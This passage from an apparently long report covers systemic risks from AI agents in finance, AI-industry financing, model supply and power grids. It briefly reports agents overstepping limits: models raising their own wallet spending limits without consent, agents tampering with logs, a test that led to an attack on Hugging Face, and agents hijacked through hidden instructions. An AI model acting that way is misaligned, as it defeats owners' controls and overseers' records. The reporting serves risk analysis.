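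| With what links to other agents? | The shop that took the money | The other side of the trade, often a clearing house |

The trade report is more informative, but each firm makes up its own codes for its algorithms, so two banks whose algorithms run on the same foundation model would report unrelated codes.

Gong's *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) traces the gap to a financial system built around accounts. One account may host several agents with different permissions, one agent may act for several owners, and one owner may use many agents. Knowing that an account was allowed to pay therefore doesn't reveal which agent paid or whether it followed its instructions.

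A payment can also be technically valid without being what the owner wanted, and its record would probably look normal. Peter Denton's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* recounts how an OpenAI agent spent $31 of a Washington Post journalist's money on a dozen eggs without asking for confirmation.

### How many decisions a thousand agents make

Even a complete list of agents would say little about how many independent decisions they make. The formula for shared faults gave the variance of the average outcome of N agents as s²[r + (1 − r)/N], where r is the correlation between any two agents. A group of n independent agents would have a variance of s²/n. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number* of independent decision-makers:

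n = N/(1 + (N − 1)r)

For 1,000 agents with a correlation of 0.5, the equivalent number of independent agents is 1,000/500.5, or about two. Survey statisticians use the same formula because ten members of one family give them less information than ten strangers would.

| Correlation (r) | Effective number, 1,000 agents | Effective number, 1,000,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
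| 0.01 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.08 | 12 | 12.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/r. This number is only a rough guide to the danger, because correlation alone doesn't determine how often most of the agents fail together.

A supervisor could estimate the effective number without identifying any of the agents, if market records separated agents' orders from people's. Suppose each of 1,000 agents sells a certain bond on 10% of days. If they decide independently, the daily share that sells will have a standard deviation of about one percentage point. If the actual figure is 6.7 points, the agents behave like only 20 independent agents. But the supervisor couldn't tell from this estimate whether the agents share a flaw or are all responding sensibly to the same news, and would miss a shared flaw that had not yet caused trouble.

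The number of agents, N, is hard to determine. An agent can start copies of itself for one task and close them minutes later, and a single running program can serve thousands of customers in turn. A count at noon might be ten times the count at midnight even though the risk is the same.

### Limits that one owner can multiply

Cheap copies also weaken rules that apply to each account. Suppose a payments company lets every agent account pay out up to £500 a day without human approval. An owner who wants to move £200,000 in a day without approval needs 400 accounts. If each account costs £1 to open, the owner spends £400. Halving the limit to £250 raises that only to £800.

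Making accounts harder to open works better than lowering the limit. If the owner must pay a different real person £200 for the use of their name on each account, moving the money under the original limit costs £80,000.

Computer scientists call the use of many false identities a *Sybil attack*. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, a network cannot reliably stop one participant from posing as many, except under unrealistic assumptions. Banks faced a version of this problem long before AI. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some people split their money into smaller sums to avoid a report. The rules now require banks to add up the cash transactions they know one person has made in a day.

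Adding up an owner's agent accounts would work the same way, but only if the payments company knows who owns each agent. It would not help with 1,000 households that each stay under their own limit while their agents all make the same mistake. A supervisor could anticipate that only by knowing which model the agents share.

### What identical copies make easier

Identical agents are easier to inspect than a varied group. If a flaw shows up once in every 1,000 tasks, testers need to run about 3,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it. Those 3,000 tasks are enough to test 1,000 identical copies, but testing 1,000 different agents to the same standard takes three million. Once testers find the flaw, the developer can correct every copy with a single update, which is much faster than retraining a thousand human traders.

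This works only while the copies stay identical. Two copies of one purchasing agent may behave differently if their owners have given them different instructions or if they have stored different notes from past tasks. The channel that delivers a correction can also deliver a fault, as happened with the CrowdStrike update. CrowdStrike's correction then could not reach many of the machines that had already crashed. An update also does not reverse payments that agents have already made.

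Agents outside the developer's control may never receive the update, so the advantage of copies still depends on someone being able to trace where they are running.

### Agents in customers' accounts

Michael Barr's statement in November 2026 about agents in retail bank accounts suggests that this problem has already reached large banks. Infobae reports that the banks could not check whether the agents were genuine or whether the account holders had consented, but Barr named no banks and gave no number of incidents. An agent without verifiable authorisation may still be doing what the customer wants, for example if the customer gave it a password and asked it to pay a bill.

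An agent that logs in with a customer's password looks the same to the bank as the customer. It has all the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate trail in the bank's records, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*.

Several institutions had already set restrictions in October, weeks after Meta launched the personal assistant Muse. JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and the broker Charles Schwab block outside agents from acting in customers' accounts. JPMorgan and Citigroup still let customers share read-only data, such as balances, through approved services. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* reports that Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account, and is working with agent suppliers so that customers can trace any funds an agent has moved.

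Wells Fargo chose not to block agents, but its terms from 24 November treat every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer and disclaim any duty to monitor agents, according to National Law Review. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Citigroup, Citizens and PNC have also changed their terms to make customers responsible for their agents. Such terms shift the cost of a mistake onto the customer but do not help the bank identify which payments agents made.

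The evidence of actual harm is thin. Schwab blocks 10 to 20 attempts a week by unauthorised agents to move clients' money, and its chief executive said the number was not high. A source familiar with Morgan Stanley, which also blocks outside agents, said the bank had not seen rogue agents in its systems. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*, which cites both remarks, adds that the reports do not establish widespread unauthorised transfers or losses. However, banks can only count the agents they recognise, which is hard to do when an agent has a valid password.

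Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion of deposits that earn no interest, and paying 3% on them would cost about $47 billion a year, according to The Paypers. This is a reason not to treat their restrictions as proof of damage, though the security concern may still be valid.

### Identifiers and registers

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) makes the best-known proposal for telling agents apart, which is to give an identifier to each *instance* of a system. An instance is a running copy with its own user and task, and one model may work for millions of people at once. Others could use the identifier to look up information about the agent, such as past incidents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) adds ways to tie an agent to a person or company legally responsible for it and to certify claims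 about how it behaves.

In one possible register, an agent's owner proves their identity once, to a bank or another registrar. The registrar issues the agent an identifier and records its owner, developer and model version. A shop or payments company looks up the identifier before accepting an order from the agent. The registrar can withdraw the identifier if the agent misbehaves.

Denton, who works in the Bank of England's payments operations but writes in a personal capacity, draws on the 2025 paper to suggest requiring registration of *wallets* that agents control, meaning accounts or programs they can pay from. He would add caps on value and a procedure for flagging unusual activity. Registering wallets has a practical advantage over registering agents, because the number of copies an owner runs doesn't matter if they all draw on one wallet with one limit.

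Voluntary registers have had a poor start. A standard called ERC-8004 lets people list agents on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, and collect feedback about them. Gong cites two 2026 studies of these listings. One found that many were placeholders with no active agent behind them, and the other found that a small group of agents accounted for most of the richer evidence of activity. Registers can therefore overstate the number of agents as well as understate it.

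### Proof that the owner agreed

An identifier shows which agent is asking to pay, but not whether its owner agreed to the payment. Several protocols use a digital signature to show that agreement. The household's phone holds a secret key and uses it to sign a *mandate*, such as "one washing machine, up to £450, by Friday". Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and if the agent changes £450 to £4,500, the check fails. The payments company then only has to compare the order with the mandate and confirm that the household has not withdrawn it.

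Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, launched in September 2025, a customer who is present signs the final basket, while one who will be away signs the conditions in advance. Another signed message can be used to notify the card network and the customer's bank that an agent took part, which an ordinary card record would not show. Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy to let companies know when a personal agent is acting for a customer, according to National Law Review.

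A valid signature doesn't stop an agent from using a mandate more than once. If the purchasing agent runs five copies of itself and each shows the £450 mandate to a different shop, all five shops will find it valid, and the household could pay up to £2,250 for five washing machines. Somebody has to keep a running total, and the payments company is best placed to do it because all five payments pass through it.

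The x402 protocol from Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency company, solves the narrower problem of payment. When an agent asks a website for, say, a price feed, the site replies with payment instructions. The agent sends a signed payment, a third party checks and settles it, and the site releases the data. According to Chainalysis figures reported in BTC-ECHO's *Bankansturm in Minuten?*, AI systems have started more than 138 million x402 transactions, most of them tiny. That is good evidence that agents can pay at scale, but the seller can complete a sale without learning who owns the agent or what the owner allowed it to do.

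In the most relevant test so far, researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that nine of ten models could raise their own spending limits without human consent, according to BTC-ECHO. The limits were on wallets from Circle, which issues a digital currency tied to the dollar. A limit that the agent can change offers little protection, even if the owner signed the mandate carefully.

Gong recommends enforcing spending caps, approved recipients and expiry dates as close to the wallet as possible, so that they still apply if the software directing the agent misbehaves. The broker Robinhood already sells accounts for agents with similar controls. The accounts keep the money separate, set limits and include a switch that stops the agent, but the customer bears the risk, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*.

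Official standards are at an earlier stage. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 and made agent identity one of its core research priorities, as Anita Srinivasan describes in a 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal. NIST's concept paper sets out how existing identity standards could be adapted to agents, but it is still far from a standard that a bank could require its customers' agents to meet.

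### Records at each handover

Mandates cover delegation from an owner to an agent, but that agent may then pass part of the job to other agents. Suppose a coordinating agent from one company hands a task to a second company's agent, which calls on a third company's. Srinivasan points out that if the result is harmful, no person chose that combination of agents, and the deployer may not know which ones took part. She would require a record of every handover showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it.

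Such records are useful only if each company labels them in a way that others can follow. OpenTelemetry, a shared project for recording what software does, gives a whole task one number and each step its own number. Each step's record also includes the number of the step that started it. An investigator who collected the records from all the companies could use these numbers to rebuild the sequence. For the wrong stock figure, the records would show the pricing agent sending "12 in stock", the purchasing agent ordering on that basis and the payment agent releasing the money.

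Gong proposes a fuller "evidence envelope" for payments in regulated finance. It would link the mandate, the budget, the other party's identity, the price quoted, the payment, the proof of delivery and any decision to refer the matter to a person. No common format exists yet. The companies would also have to store these records where agents could not alter them, since some agents in the OpenAI incident tried to tamper with logs.

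Even a complete log may not show why a failure happened. It might show that 10,000 agents sold the same bond at 10:02 after reading the same news report, but not whether they misread it. Investigators could rerun the same model version on the stored input, then change a sentence in that input to see whether the decision changes. This requires the developer to keep old versions, and because most models' output is partly random, one run proves little. Gong describes a system called EigenAI that removes this randomness so that others can reproduce an output exactly.

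These methods have had little testing on failures that pass through several companies' agents, which is the problem that matters most here. There appears to be no published case of investigators using such records to reconstruct one.

### Privacy, false identities and open models

A register that linked every purchase to an agent and every agent to a person would be a detailed record of private life, but much of the information a supervisor needs is less intrusive. A supervisor could measure common exposure from totals alone, for example if payments companies reported that 60% of yesterday's agent payments came from one model version. Enforcing a limit per owner requires names, but payments companies already have those for their own customers. Tracing a failure across several companies is harder to reconcile with privacy because somebody must combine their records. Gong would keep the evidence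 with the firms and open it to auditors and supervisors when required.

Criminals can also forge or borrow identities. A signature proves only that someone used the right key. A thief may have stolen the key, or the registered owner may have lent their name for a fee. Six banks, including NatWest and Bank of America, warned in September 2026 that fraudsters could impersonate or take over agents, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026).

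A hijacked agent is harder to detect than a fake one because its identifier and mandate are both valid. FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* reports that the Bank Policy Institute, an American banking lobby, argues that agents should not yet have access to accounts, because a fraudster could empty an account by slipping an agent a hidden instruction. A narrow mandate would not prevent such an attack, but if the payments company enforced a £450 cap, the household could lose no more than that.

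Open-weight models are a more basic difficulty for any register that relies on developers. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run a copy privately and remove its identifier. The obvious answer is to check agents at the point of payment, where it doesn't matter who trained the model. Denton responds similarly to the objection that agents could pay in cryptocurrency, arguing that most economic activity still runs through regulated finance and that these agents usually have to convert their cryptocurrency into ordinary money at some point.

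A check at the point of payment can confirm an agent's owner and mandate more easily than it can confirm which model the agent runs on. An agent could run on an altered open model but declare a well-known one, which would distort the supervisor's totals for each model. Special hardware can verify the software running on it, but household agents are unlikely to use such hardware soon.

Denton's two-tier system, with tighter limits for agents than for people, would also give owners a reason to pass their agents off as people, which they can do by giving the agents a password. Banks could reduce this temptation by offering agents authorized access with permissions that customers find useful. Schwab is developing connections that let agents read information but not move money. But as long as an agent with a password can do more than a registered one, the agents that a supervisor most needs to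 see may be the least likely to register.

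## Contracts and shared dependence among AI companies

A supervisor who could identify every AI agent and its owner would still not know whether the companies behind the agents could keep them running. A household's purchasing agent, for example, works only while its developer can pay for computing power and the cloud company can repay the loans on its data centres. A few companies supply most of the chips, computing power and models, and some of them invest in their customers or guarantee their customers' debts.

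### Who depends on whom

Nvidia makes the chips that run most large AI data centres. Its customers include the five companies the Bank of England calls AI *hyperscalers* (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) and *neoclouds*, which are younger companies, such as CoreWeave, that rent out computing power. Buyers often reserve capacity years ahead under *take-or-pay* contracts, which require them to pay for it even if they do not use it. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power, sell access to their models to deployers, and hire outside firms to test those models.

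Suppliers also invest in their customers. The table lists some recent deals described in The Straits Times' *Nvidia's web of AI bets*, Perera's *Who Pays First* (2026), the German article *500 Milliarden-Dollar-Versprechen ohne Geldfluss* and Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026).

| Companies | Arrangement | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and CoreWeave | Nvidia buys computing capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to anyone else | Up to $6.3 billion | The Straits Times |
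| Nvidia and Meta, October 2026 | Nvidia invests in Meta's share sale | $3 billion | The Straits Times |
| Nvidia and SB Energy, August 2026 | Nvidia guarantees nine buildings on a data-centre campus for OpenAI | Up to $105 billion | Perera |
| Broadcom and Anthropic | Broadcom, another chip maker, guarantees about 85% of a $35 billion deal | About $30 billion | *500 Milliarden-Dollar-Versprechen ohne Geldfluss* |
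| SpaceX and its lenders, November 2026 | SpaceX borrows to fund access to chips | $32 billion | Bloomberg |

Announced amounts are a poor guide to what a company owes. In September 2025, Nvidia signed a letter of intent to put up to $100 billion into OpenAI's data centres. By February 2026, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that sum was "never a commitment", according to The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026). In July, reports put a planned Nvidia guarantee for OpenAI at $250 billion, but the guarantees Nvidia agreed in August were capped at $105 billion. Banks and asset managers also offered up to $500 billion to finance purchases by Nvidia's customers, but these offers were statements of intent, and none of the money had been paid by November.

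### How circular financing works

Nvidia owns a stake in OpenAI, which runs its models on Nvidia's chips. In a simplified version of this arrangement, a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on chips that cost the chip maker $2.5 billion to produce. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales and $7.5 billion of gross profit. It also holds shares it bought for $10 billion, but its cash has fallen by only $2.5 billion. The developer has $10 billion of new equipment and can serve more customers, so it reports growth too.

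The chips are real, and the deal works out well if deployers eventually pay enough to use the models. But outsiders cannot tell how many chips the developer would have bought with revenue from its customers alone. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that circular financing makes the underlying demand hard to gauge. If the developer fails, the chip maker loses its $10 billion investment and a customer.

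A guarantee ties Nvidia and OpenAI together without an initial payment. SB Energy is building a data-center campus in Ohio for OpenAI, and Nvidia's promise to cover certain losses makes lenders more willing to finance it. In exchange, OpenAI agreed that the campus would use only Nvidia equipment, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). Nvidia also paid $1.5 billion in advance for shares in SB Energy.

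If a tenant stopped paying because demand for AI had collapsed, Nvidia would owe money under the guarantee just as its chip sales were falling. Anyone relying on the guarantee therefore faces what bankers call *wrong-way risk*, in which their exposure to a company grows as that company becomes less able to pay.

The Ohio guarantees cannot cause such a loss yet. As Perera explains, each takes effect only when its building is ready for use, and Nvidia expects the first to be ready in the financial year that begins on 31 January 2028. After that, the main payment is due only if the tenant seriously defaults and has had time to put it right, and Nvidia has completed its checks. Nvidia said on 17 November 2026 that it had paid nothing under any of its guarantees.

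### What happens if revenue falls short

Suppose a developer expects $20 billion of revenue in a year. It owes a cloud company $15 billion under a take-or-pay contract and has $3 billion of other costs. The cloud company has no other customers, spends $3 billion running its data centres and owes its lenders $10 billion that year.

| | Expected | Revenue 30% lower |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's revenue | $20 billion | $14 billion |
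| Left to pay the cloud company, which is owed $15 billion | $17 billion | $11 billion |
| Left to pay the lenders, who are owed $10 billion | $12 billion | $8 billion |

The lenders lose $2 billion although the cloud company has done nothing wrong. If the developer had been free to rent less computing power, it could have cut its costs as its revenue fell, but the cloud company would still have had to repay its loans. A chip maker's guarantee could shift the lenders' loss to the chip maker.

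Lenders face another problem if the equipment wears out or becomes obsolete before the loan is repaid. If a company repays a ten-year loan in equal annual instalments, but its chips stop earning money after five years, half the loan is still outstanding. The Bank of England noted in July 2026 that most AI debt had so far paid for buildings rather than chips, and that evidence on how long chips keep their value was mixed. It also cited a JP Morgan estimate that companies may need more than $2 trillion of funding for AI chips over the next five years.

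Losses could reach people who have never lent directly to an AI company. In *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes how data-centre developers borrow against leases signed by large technology companies. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lending funds hold the riskier parts of this debt. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers and related borrowers, including electricity companies.

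Even someone who has read the contracts may struggle to tell who would bear a loss. A clause in the signed guarantee for the first Ohio building, which Perera examined, lets the landlord sell the building but keep the right to future payments from Nvidia. If the tenant then failed, Nvidia would pay the previous owner, while the new owner and its bank would have an empty building. No filing shows that a landlord has used the clause, but a bank that knew only that Nvidia had guaranteed the building could badly misjudge its own risk.

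In November 2026, the Bank of England described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It concluded that the rapid growth of this financing was deepening links across the global financial system, making stress in one area increasingly likely to spread to others. According to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*, the Bank estimated that the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceeded $4 trillion. Off-balance-sheet commitments are promises that accounting rules do not count as debt, such as leases that have not started.

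In the Bank's July report, staff modelled the damage a reversal could do in Britain. They assumed that disappointment about AI's productivity and profits would make American share prices fall by 45% over six quarters. They also assumed that companies' borrowing costs would rise by 3.5 percentage points relative to those of safe borrowers, and that the dollar would fall persistently. In the model, UK GDP fell by 2.2 percentage points. More expensive credit accounted for about 1.1 points of that, and lower share prices for about 0.8.

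British banks had withstood harsher conditions in stress tests, and the Bank judged that a fall in share prices alone was unlikely to threaten financial stability directly. But government bond markets kept working in the scenario, and the consequences could have been worse if they had not. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve has a similar concern, according to Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt*. He warned that a reversal in AI investment could force indebted hedge funds to sell assets quickly, much like the ten funds that had to sell their bonds.

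### Why the financial danger may be smaller

Supplier finance is common in industries where customers need expensive equipment before they can earn anything. Car makers lend to car buyers, and aircraft makers have long helped airlines pay for planes. Michael Cusumano, a management professor at MIT, told The Straits Times that Nvidia was essentially becoming a bank and that this was a smart way to invest its profits. If Nvidia ran its own data centres instead, it would compete with its biggest customers.

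The Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion of leases, contracts and guarantees at seven technology companies. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) rebuilt the total from company filings and found that most of it was the companies' own leases and orders. Guarantees for other companies made up about 4%, or roughly $120 billion. The Federal Reserve cautions that the total is not directly comparable with debt, partly because it adds up payments due over many years without discounting the later ones.

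Many of the companies that made these promises are very profitable. Nvidia's guarantees could cost it at most $118 billion, less than two quarters' profit at its recent rate of $64.9 billion a quarter. TVN24's *Wielki bank obawia się bańki i ostrzega przed "gwałtowną korektą"* reports that Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, said in December 2025 that AI companies, unlike those of the dotcom bubble, had positive cash flows, but that this did not mean all of them would succeed.

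That comfort has since weakened. The Bank of England reported in July 2026 that the hyperscalers' free cash flow, the money left after investment, was falling and that they were borrowing more. Investors are also treating weaker borrowers differently from strong ones. According to *500 Milliarden-Dollar-Versprechen ohne Geldfluss*, Huang had wanted Nvidia to guarantee up to 25% of its customers' project costs, but by November lenders wanted more than that for riskier companies.

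The telephone industry shows how supplier finance can go wrong. By 2000, Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment, had promised customers about $8 billion in financing, and it lost heavily when many of the young companies it had lent to failed. But telephone networks mostly kept working. WorldCom, one of the largest American telephone companies, went bankrupt in 2002 but kept carrying calls and data while it reorganised.

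AI services could survive a financial failure in the same way. A bankrupt cloud company's data centres are worth more to its lenders if they keep running, and other developers might rent them. Investors can also lose a great deal of money without any agents failing. World Journal reports that companies in the Nasdaq Composite share index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in the week before the Bank's November report, but the Bank found only limited effects on other markets.

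If funding collapsed, deployers would probably first see higher prices, tighter usage limits and the withdrawal of models that cost too much to run. A sudden interruption is more likely to come from a decision or a fault at the model's supplier.

### When a model stops, changes or disappears

A deployer can lose access to a model even when every company involved is solvent, as happened when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was suspended in June 2026. Any agent built to use only that model needed a replacement model, even if the deployer's own software worked well. Anthropic had published the model's safety documentation only on 9 June, so many deployers probably still had agents that could go back to an older model. A suspension after a year of use would have been harder to manage, because deployers would have adapted more of their instructions and tests to the model.

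Changes to a model that remains available can be harder to notice. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same programming problems. The share of answers that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the newer version added formatting marks around its code. A person would delete the marks, but an agent that passed the answer straight to another program would fail.

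Many developers let deployers keep using a fixed version of a model, which prevents such surprises until the developer retires that version. The deployer then has to test its agents on a new version. This may take an afternoon for a shopping assistant, but a bank that uses an agent to approve payments may need weeks to check unusual cases and satisfy its own risk managers.

A developer can also cut off a single deployer for non-technical reasons, such as a change in the deployer's ownership. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, and proposed 12 November as the final date. SpaceX, which owns OpenAI's rival xAI, had bought Cursor before the announcement.

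Cursor had about eleven weeks' notice, and its tool could also run on other developers' models. In June 2025, Anthropic gave Windsurf, another coding tool, less than five days' notice before cutting most of its direct access to Claude models, amid reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. The tools' users had no say in either dispute.

A deployer that loses access to a model can usually buy access to another, but if thousands lose the same model on the same day, the remaining developers may not have enough computing power to serve them all. Suppose three developers serve 50%, 30% and 20% of all demand, and each could serve 15% more than it does now. If the largest stops, the other two can take on only 7.5% of total demand. That is enough for 15% of the displaced users, even if all of them have contracts with a second supplier and have tested the switch.

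The same shortage can occur with cloud companies, which the developers themselves depend on. Milliken and Seers write in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank's November 2026 report cited recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services as a reason for financial firms not to rely on a single provider of critical software. A firm that buys models from two developers has little protection against an outage if both run in the same data centres. It may not know whether they do, since developers rarely tell customers where each request is processed.

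### A testing firm with several clients

Developers also share suppliers that deployers never deal with. Irregular, an Israeli company that tests the security of AI models, was involved in incidents at both Meta and Google in 2026. Its earlier clients included OpenAI and Anthropic. This shows that a single supplier can connect rival developers, though it does not establish that the two incidents had the same cause or that Irregular was to blame for either.

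Testing firms may need to run unreleased models with some safeguards switched off and give them tools for attacking computers. If a firm reuses a faulty test environment for several clients, the same flaw could let models from different developers reach real computers. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test that OpenAI ran itself, so keeping tests in-house does not by itself remove this danger.

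A shared tester can also give several developers the same false reassurance. Suppose five models have the same flaw, and each test has a 10% chance of missing it. If five firms each test one model and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss the flaw is 1 in 100,000. If one firm uses the same test on every model, and the test catches the flaw in either all of them or none, the chance that all five pass is 1 in 10.

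But a firm that tests many models can compare them and warn its other clients after finding a problem at one. Five inexperienced firms might each miss far more than 10% of flaws. A developer that hires a second tester therefore gains most if that tester designs its own tests and runs them in a separate environment.

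## Power grids, software supply and public services

AI agents could contribute to power failures, breakdowns in widely used software and the withholding of welfare payments. Households have fewer alternatives in these cases than when a shopping agent loses access to its model and they have to shop for themselves. The evidence is strongest for electricity, where automatic equipment has already acted simultaneously on a large scale, and weakest for welfare, where nobody appears to use interacting agents yet.

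### Agents at four levels of a power grid

Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment. Operators keep power stations and batteries in reserve to correct small mismatches. If a mismatch is too large, protective equipment disconnects customers or power stations, which can lead to a blackout.

Darius and colleagues describe a future grid with agents at four levels. In the home, agents run the heating, washing machine, solar panels and battery, and a home energy manager coordinates them to keep the bill low. An aggregator's agent pools many homes into a "virtual power plant" and sells their flexibility on the electricity market. At the national level, agents forecast supply and demand, relieve overloaded lines and allocate reserves. Across borders, agents trade power and help keep the grid's frequency steady.

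In one version of the scenario, trading agents that scan the news read an optimistic forecast about renewable energy as a signal to buy. The price rises slightly, agents that follow trends buy too, and reports of the rise attract more buyers. The same feedback loop occurs in financial markets. Darius and colleagues argue that such swings would threaten the electricity supply, but a price bubble does not by itself cut anyone's power, and they do not calculate how one would cause a blackout.

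In another version, which involves the physical grid more directly, agents that learn to coordinate may develop signals that people cannot read. This can be useful, and Darius and colleagues cite work in which grid agents that chose when to communicate sent up to 30–40% fewer messages while keeping the voltage at least as stable. But operators would find it harder to tell a fault from normal traffic, and an attacker who worked out the signals could send false ones. Both versions are only scenarios, and people in control centres still run national grids.

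### Fifty cars and one cheap hour

A simpler problem can arise without trading or secret signals. Suppose 100 homes share a transformer that can carry 400 kW. Their demand peaks at 200 kW in the evening and falls to 50 kW at 3am. Fifty of the homes have an electric car that needs one hour of charging a night at 11 kW. Electricity is cheapest between 3am and 4am, so every household's agent picks that hour.

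| Cars charging at 3am | Total demand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 kW | Well below the evening peak |
| 14 | 204 kW | A new peak, higher than the evening one |
| 32 | 402 kW | Overloads the transformer |
| 50 | 600 kW | Three times the evening peak |

If the agents spread the charging over eight hours, no more than seven cars would need to charge at once, but no agent has a reason to choose a more expensive hour. Running the agents on different models would not help, because any competent agent would find the same cheap hour.

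Researchers call the new maximum a *rebound peak*. *Implementing Flexible Demand* (2017) gives the example of dishwashers that all start in the same second, when the low price begins. In *Collective effects and synchronization of demand in real-time demand response* (2022), Han, Witthaut and colleagues simulated households that used storage to respond to changing prices. The households shifted demand as intended, but they also synchronized and produced extreme peaks.

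*Smart charging without rebound peaks* (2026) reports that a rebound peak appears in nearly all simulations of cars that respond to prices, but argues that most of the effect disappears if prices also respond to the cars. As more cars plan to charge at 3am, that hour becomes more expensive, and some agents choose 2am or 4am instead. In the paper's simulation of 100 German households, this feedback removed almost all of the rebound, and the cars raised the peak by only 5%.

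This result assumes that the price already reflects what all the cars will do. If agents keep reacting to one another's last move, they may all shift their charging from 3am to 4am and then all shift it back. *Electric Vehicle Aggregation Review* (2023) describes a simulation, based on Australian household data, in which charging systems were prone to such oscillations. The price in the German simulation also depends on national demand, so it could stay low while one street's transformer is overloaded. A tariff that fixes the cheap hours months in advance does not respond to changes in demand.

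Planning can help where prices do not. The same review reports a case study from Quebec in which a method based on forecasts and past charging patterns lowered the ratio of peak to off-peak demand by 21%, at very low cost. Since 2022, British rules have required new home chargers to wait a random time, up to ten minutes by default, before they start. This prevents a sudden jump in demand, but if 50 cars were set to start at the same time and each charged for an hour, all 50 would still be charging together for 50 minutes.

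### The data centres that left the grid in Virginia

Automatic equipment on real grids has already acted at the same time, though it followed fixed rules and involved no AI agents. On the evening of 10 July 2024, data centres in northern Virginia that were using about 1,500 MW disconnected from the grid during an 82-second disturbance. In its *Incident Review*, published in January 2025, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, attributes most of the drop in demand to the way two automatic rules combined.

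The first rule governed the equipment on a power line. When a device that protects the line from lightning failed, the equipment cut the power, then tried to restore it three times from each end in case the fault had cleared. The fault was still there, so the voltage nearby dipped six times, for less than a tenth of a second each time.

The second rule determined when the data centres returned to the grid. Data centres switch to backup power when the voltage dips, and many return almost at once. But if some detect several dips in a short period, typically three within a minute, they stay on backup power until staff reconnect them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. At that moment, about 1,260 MW of demand dropped off the grid, and it did not return for hours.

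Each rule makes sense on its own, because retrying a line often restores power after a brief fault, and data centre operators have good reason to treat a supply that fails three times in a minute as unreliable. But grid planners had prepared for the sudden loss of large power stations, not large customers. When demand drops suddenly, frequency and voltage rise. Neither reached a dangerous level in this case, although grid operators had to switch off equipment that supports the voltage.

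A much larger loss, involving a form of contagion, followed on 22 July 2026. After another line failed, data centres using 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The drop in demand pushed up the voltage, which about a minute later made data centres using another 1,099 MW leave the grid too. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of twelve other states, puts the total at approximately 3,800 MW, the most it has ever lost in this way. The figures are preliminary, and the two waves add up to slightly more than that total. Demand in the area of Dominion, the local utility, fell by 22% within about a minute.

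The safeguards worked. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, reports that PJM reduced generation and the balance was back within its limits in nine minutes, while the rules allow 30. Customers returned to the grid within half an hour. But the load losses are growing. One in February 2025 came to about 1,500 MW according to PJM, or 1,800 MW according to NERC's chief engineer, cited in Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.

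Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centres were too sensitive and disconnected too early. NERC's mandatory standards do not yet cover data centres. In July 2026, federal regulators ordered NERC to submit a first set of standards for them by the end of the year, but PJM does not expect rules on staying connected through brief disturbances until 2027.

Home agents could cause a swing of the same size. If they switched about 350,000 car chargers of 11 kW each on or off at the same time, demand would change by 3,850 MW. Grid operators can monitor and telephone a few dozen data centres, but not hundreds of thousands of homes.

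### One fault in shared code

Most programs include *packages*, ready-made code that others publish in public registries, and one package may rely on dozens more. Agents can now write, review and install this code. Suppose an agent adds a faulty line to a package that handles dates, and a reviewing agent that runs on the same model misses it. Shops, banks and payments companies that use the package will install the fault with their next update, even if their own agents run on other models.

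How far the fault spreads depends partly on how quickly systems install new versions of the package. Suppose 10,000 systems use the package, and the registry removes the faulty version after an hour.

| How the systems update | Systems that install the fault |
|---|---|
| Check once a day, at random times | About 420 |
| Check every ten minutes | 10,000 |
| Wait a day before installing any new version | 0 |

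Waiting to install an update helps only if someone finds the fault in the meantime, and it delays urgent security fixes. An agent that always installs the latest version gets those fixes sooner, but it also exposes its owner to any flaws the new version introduces.

### Two tests that reached real software

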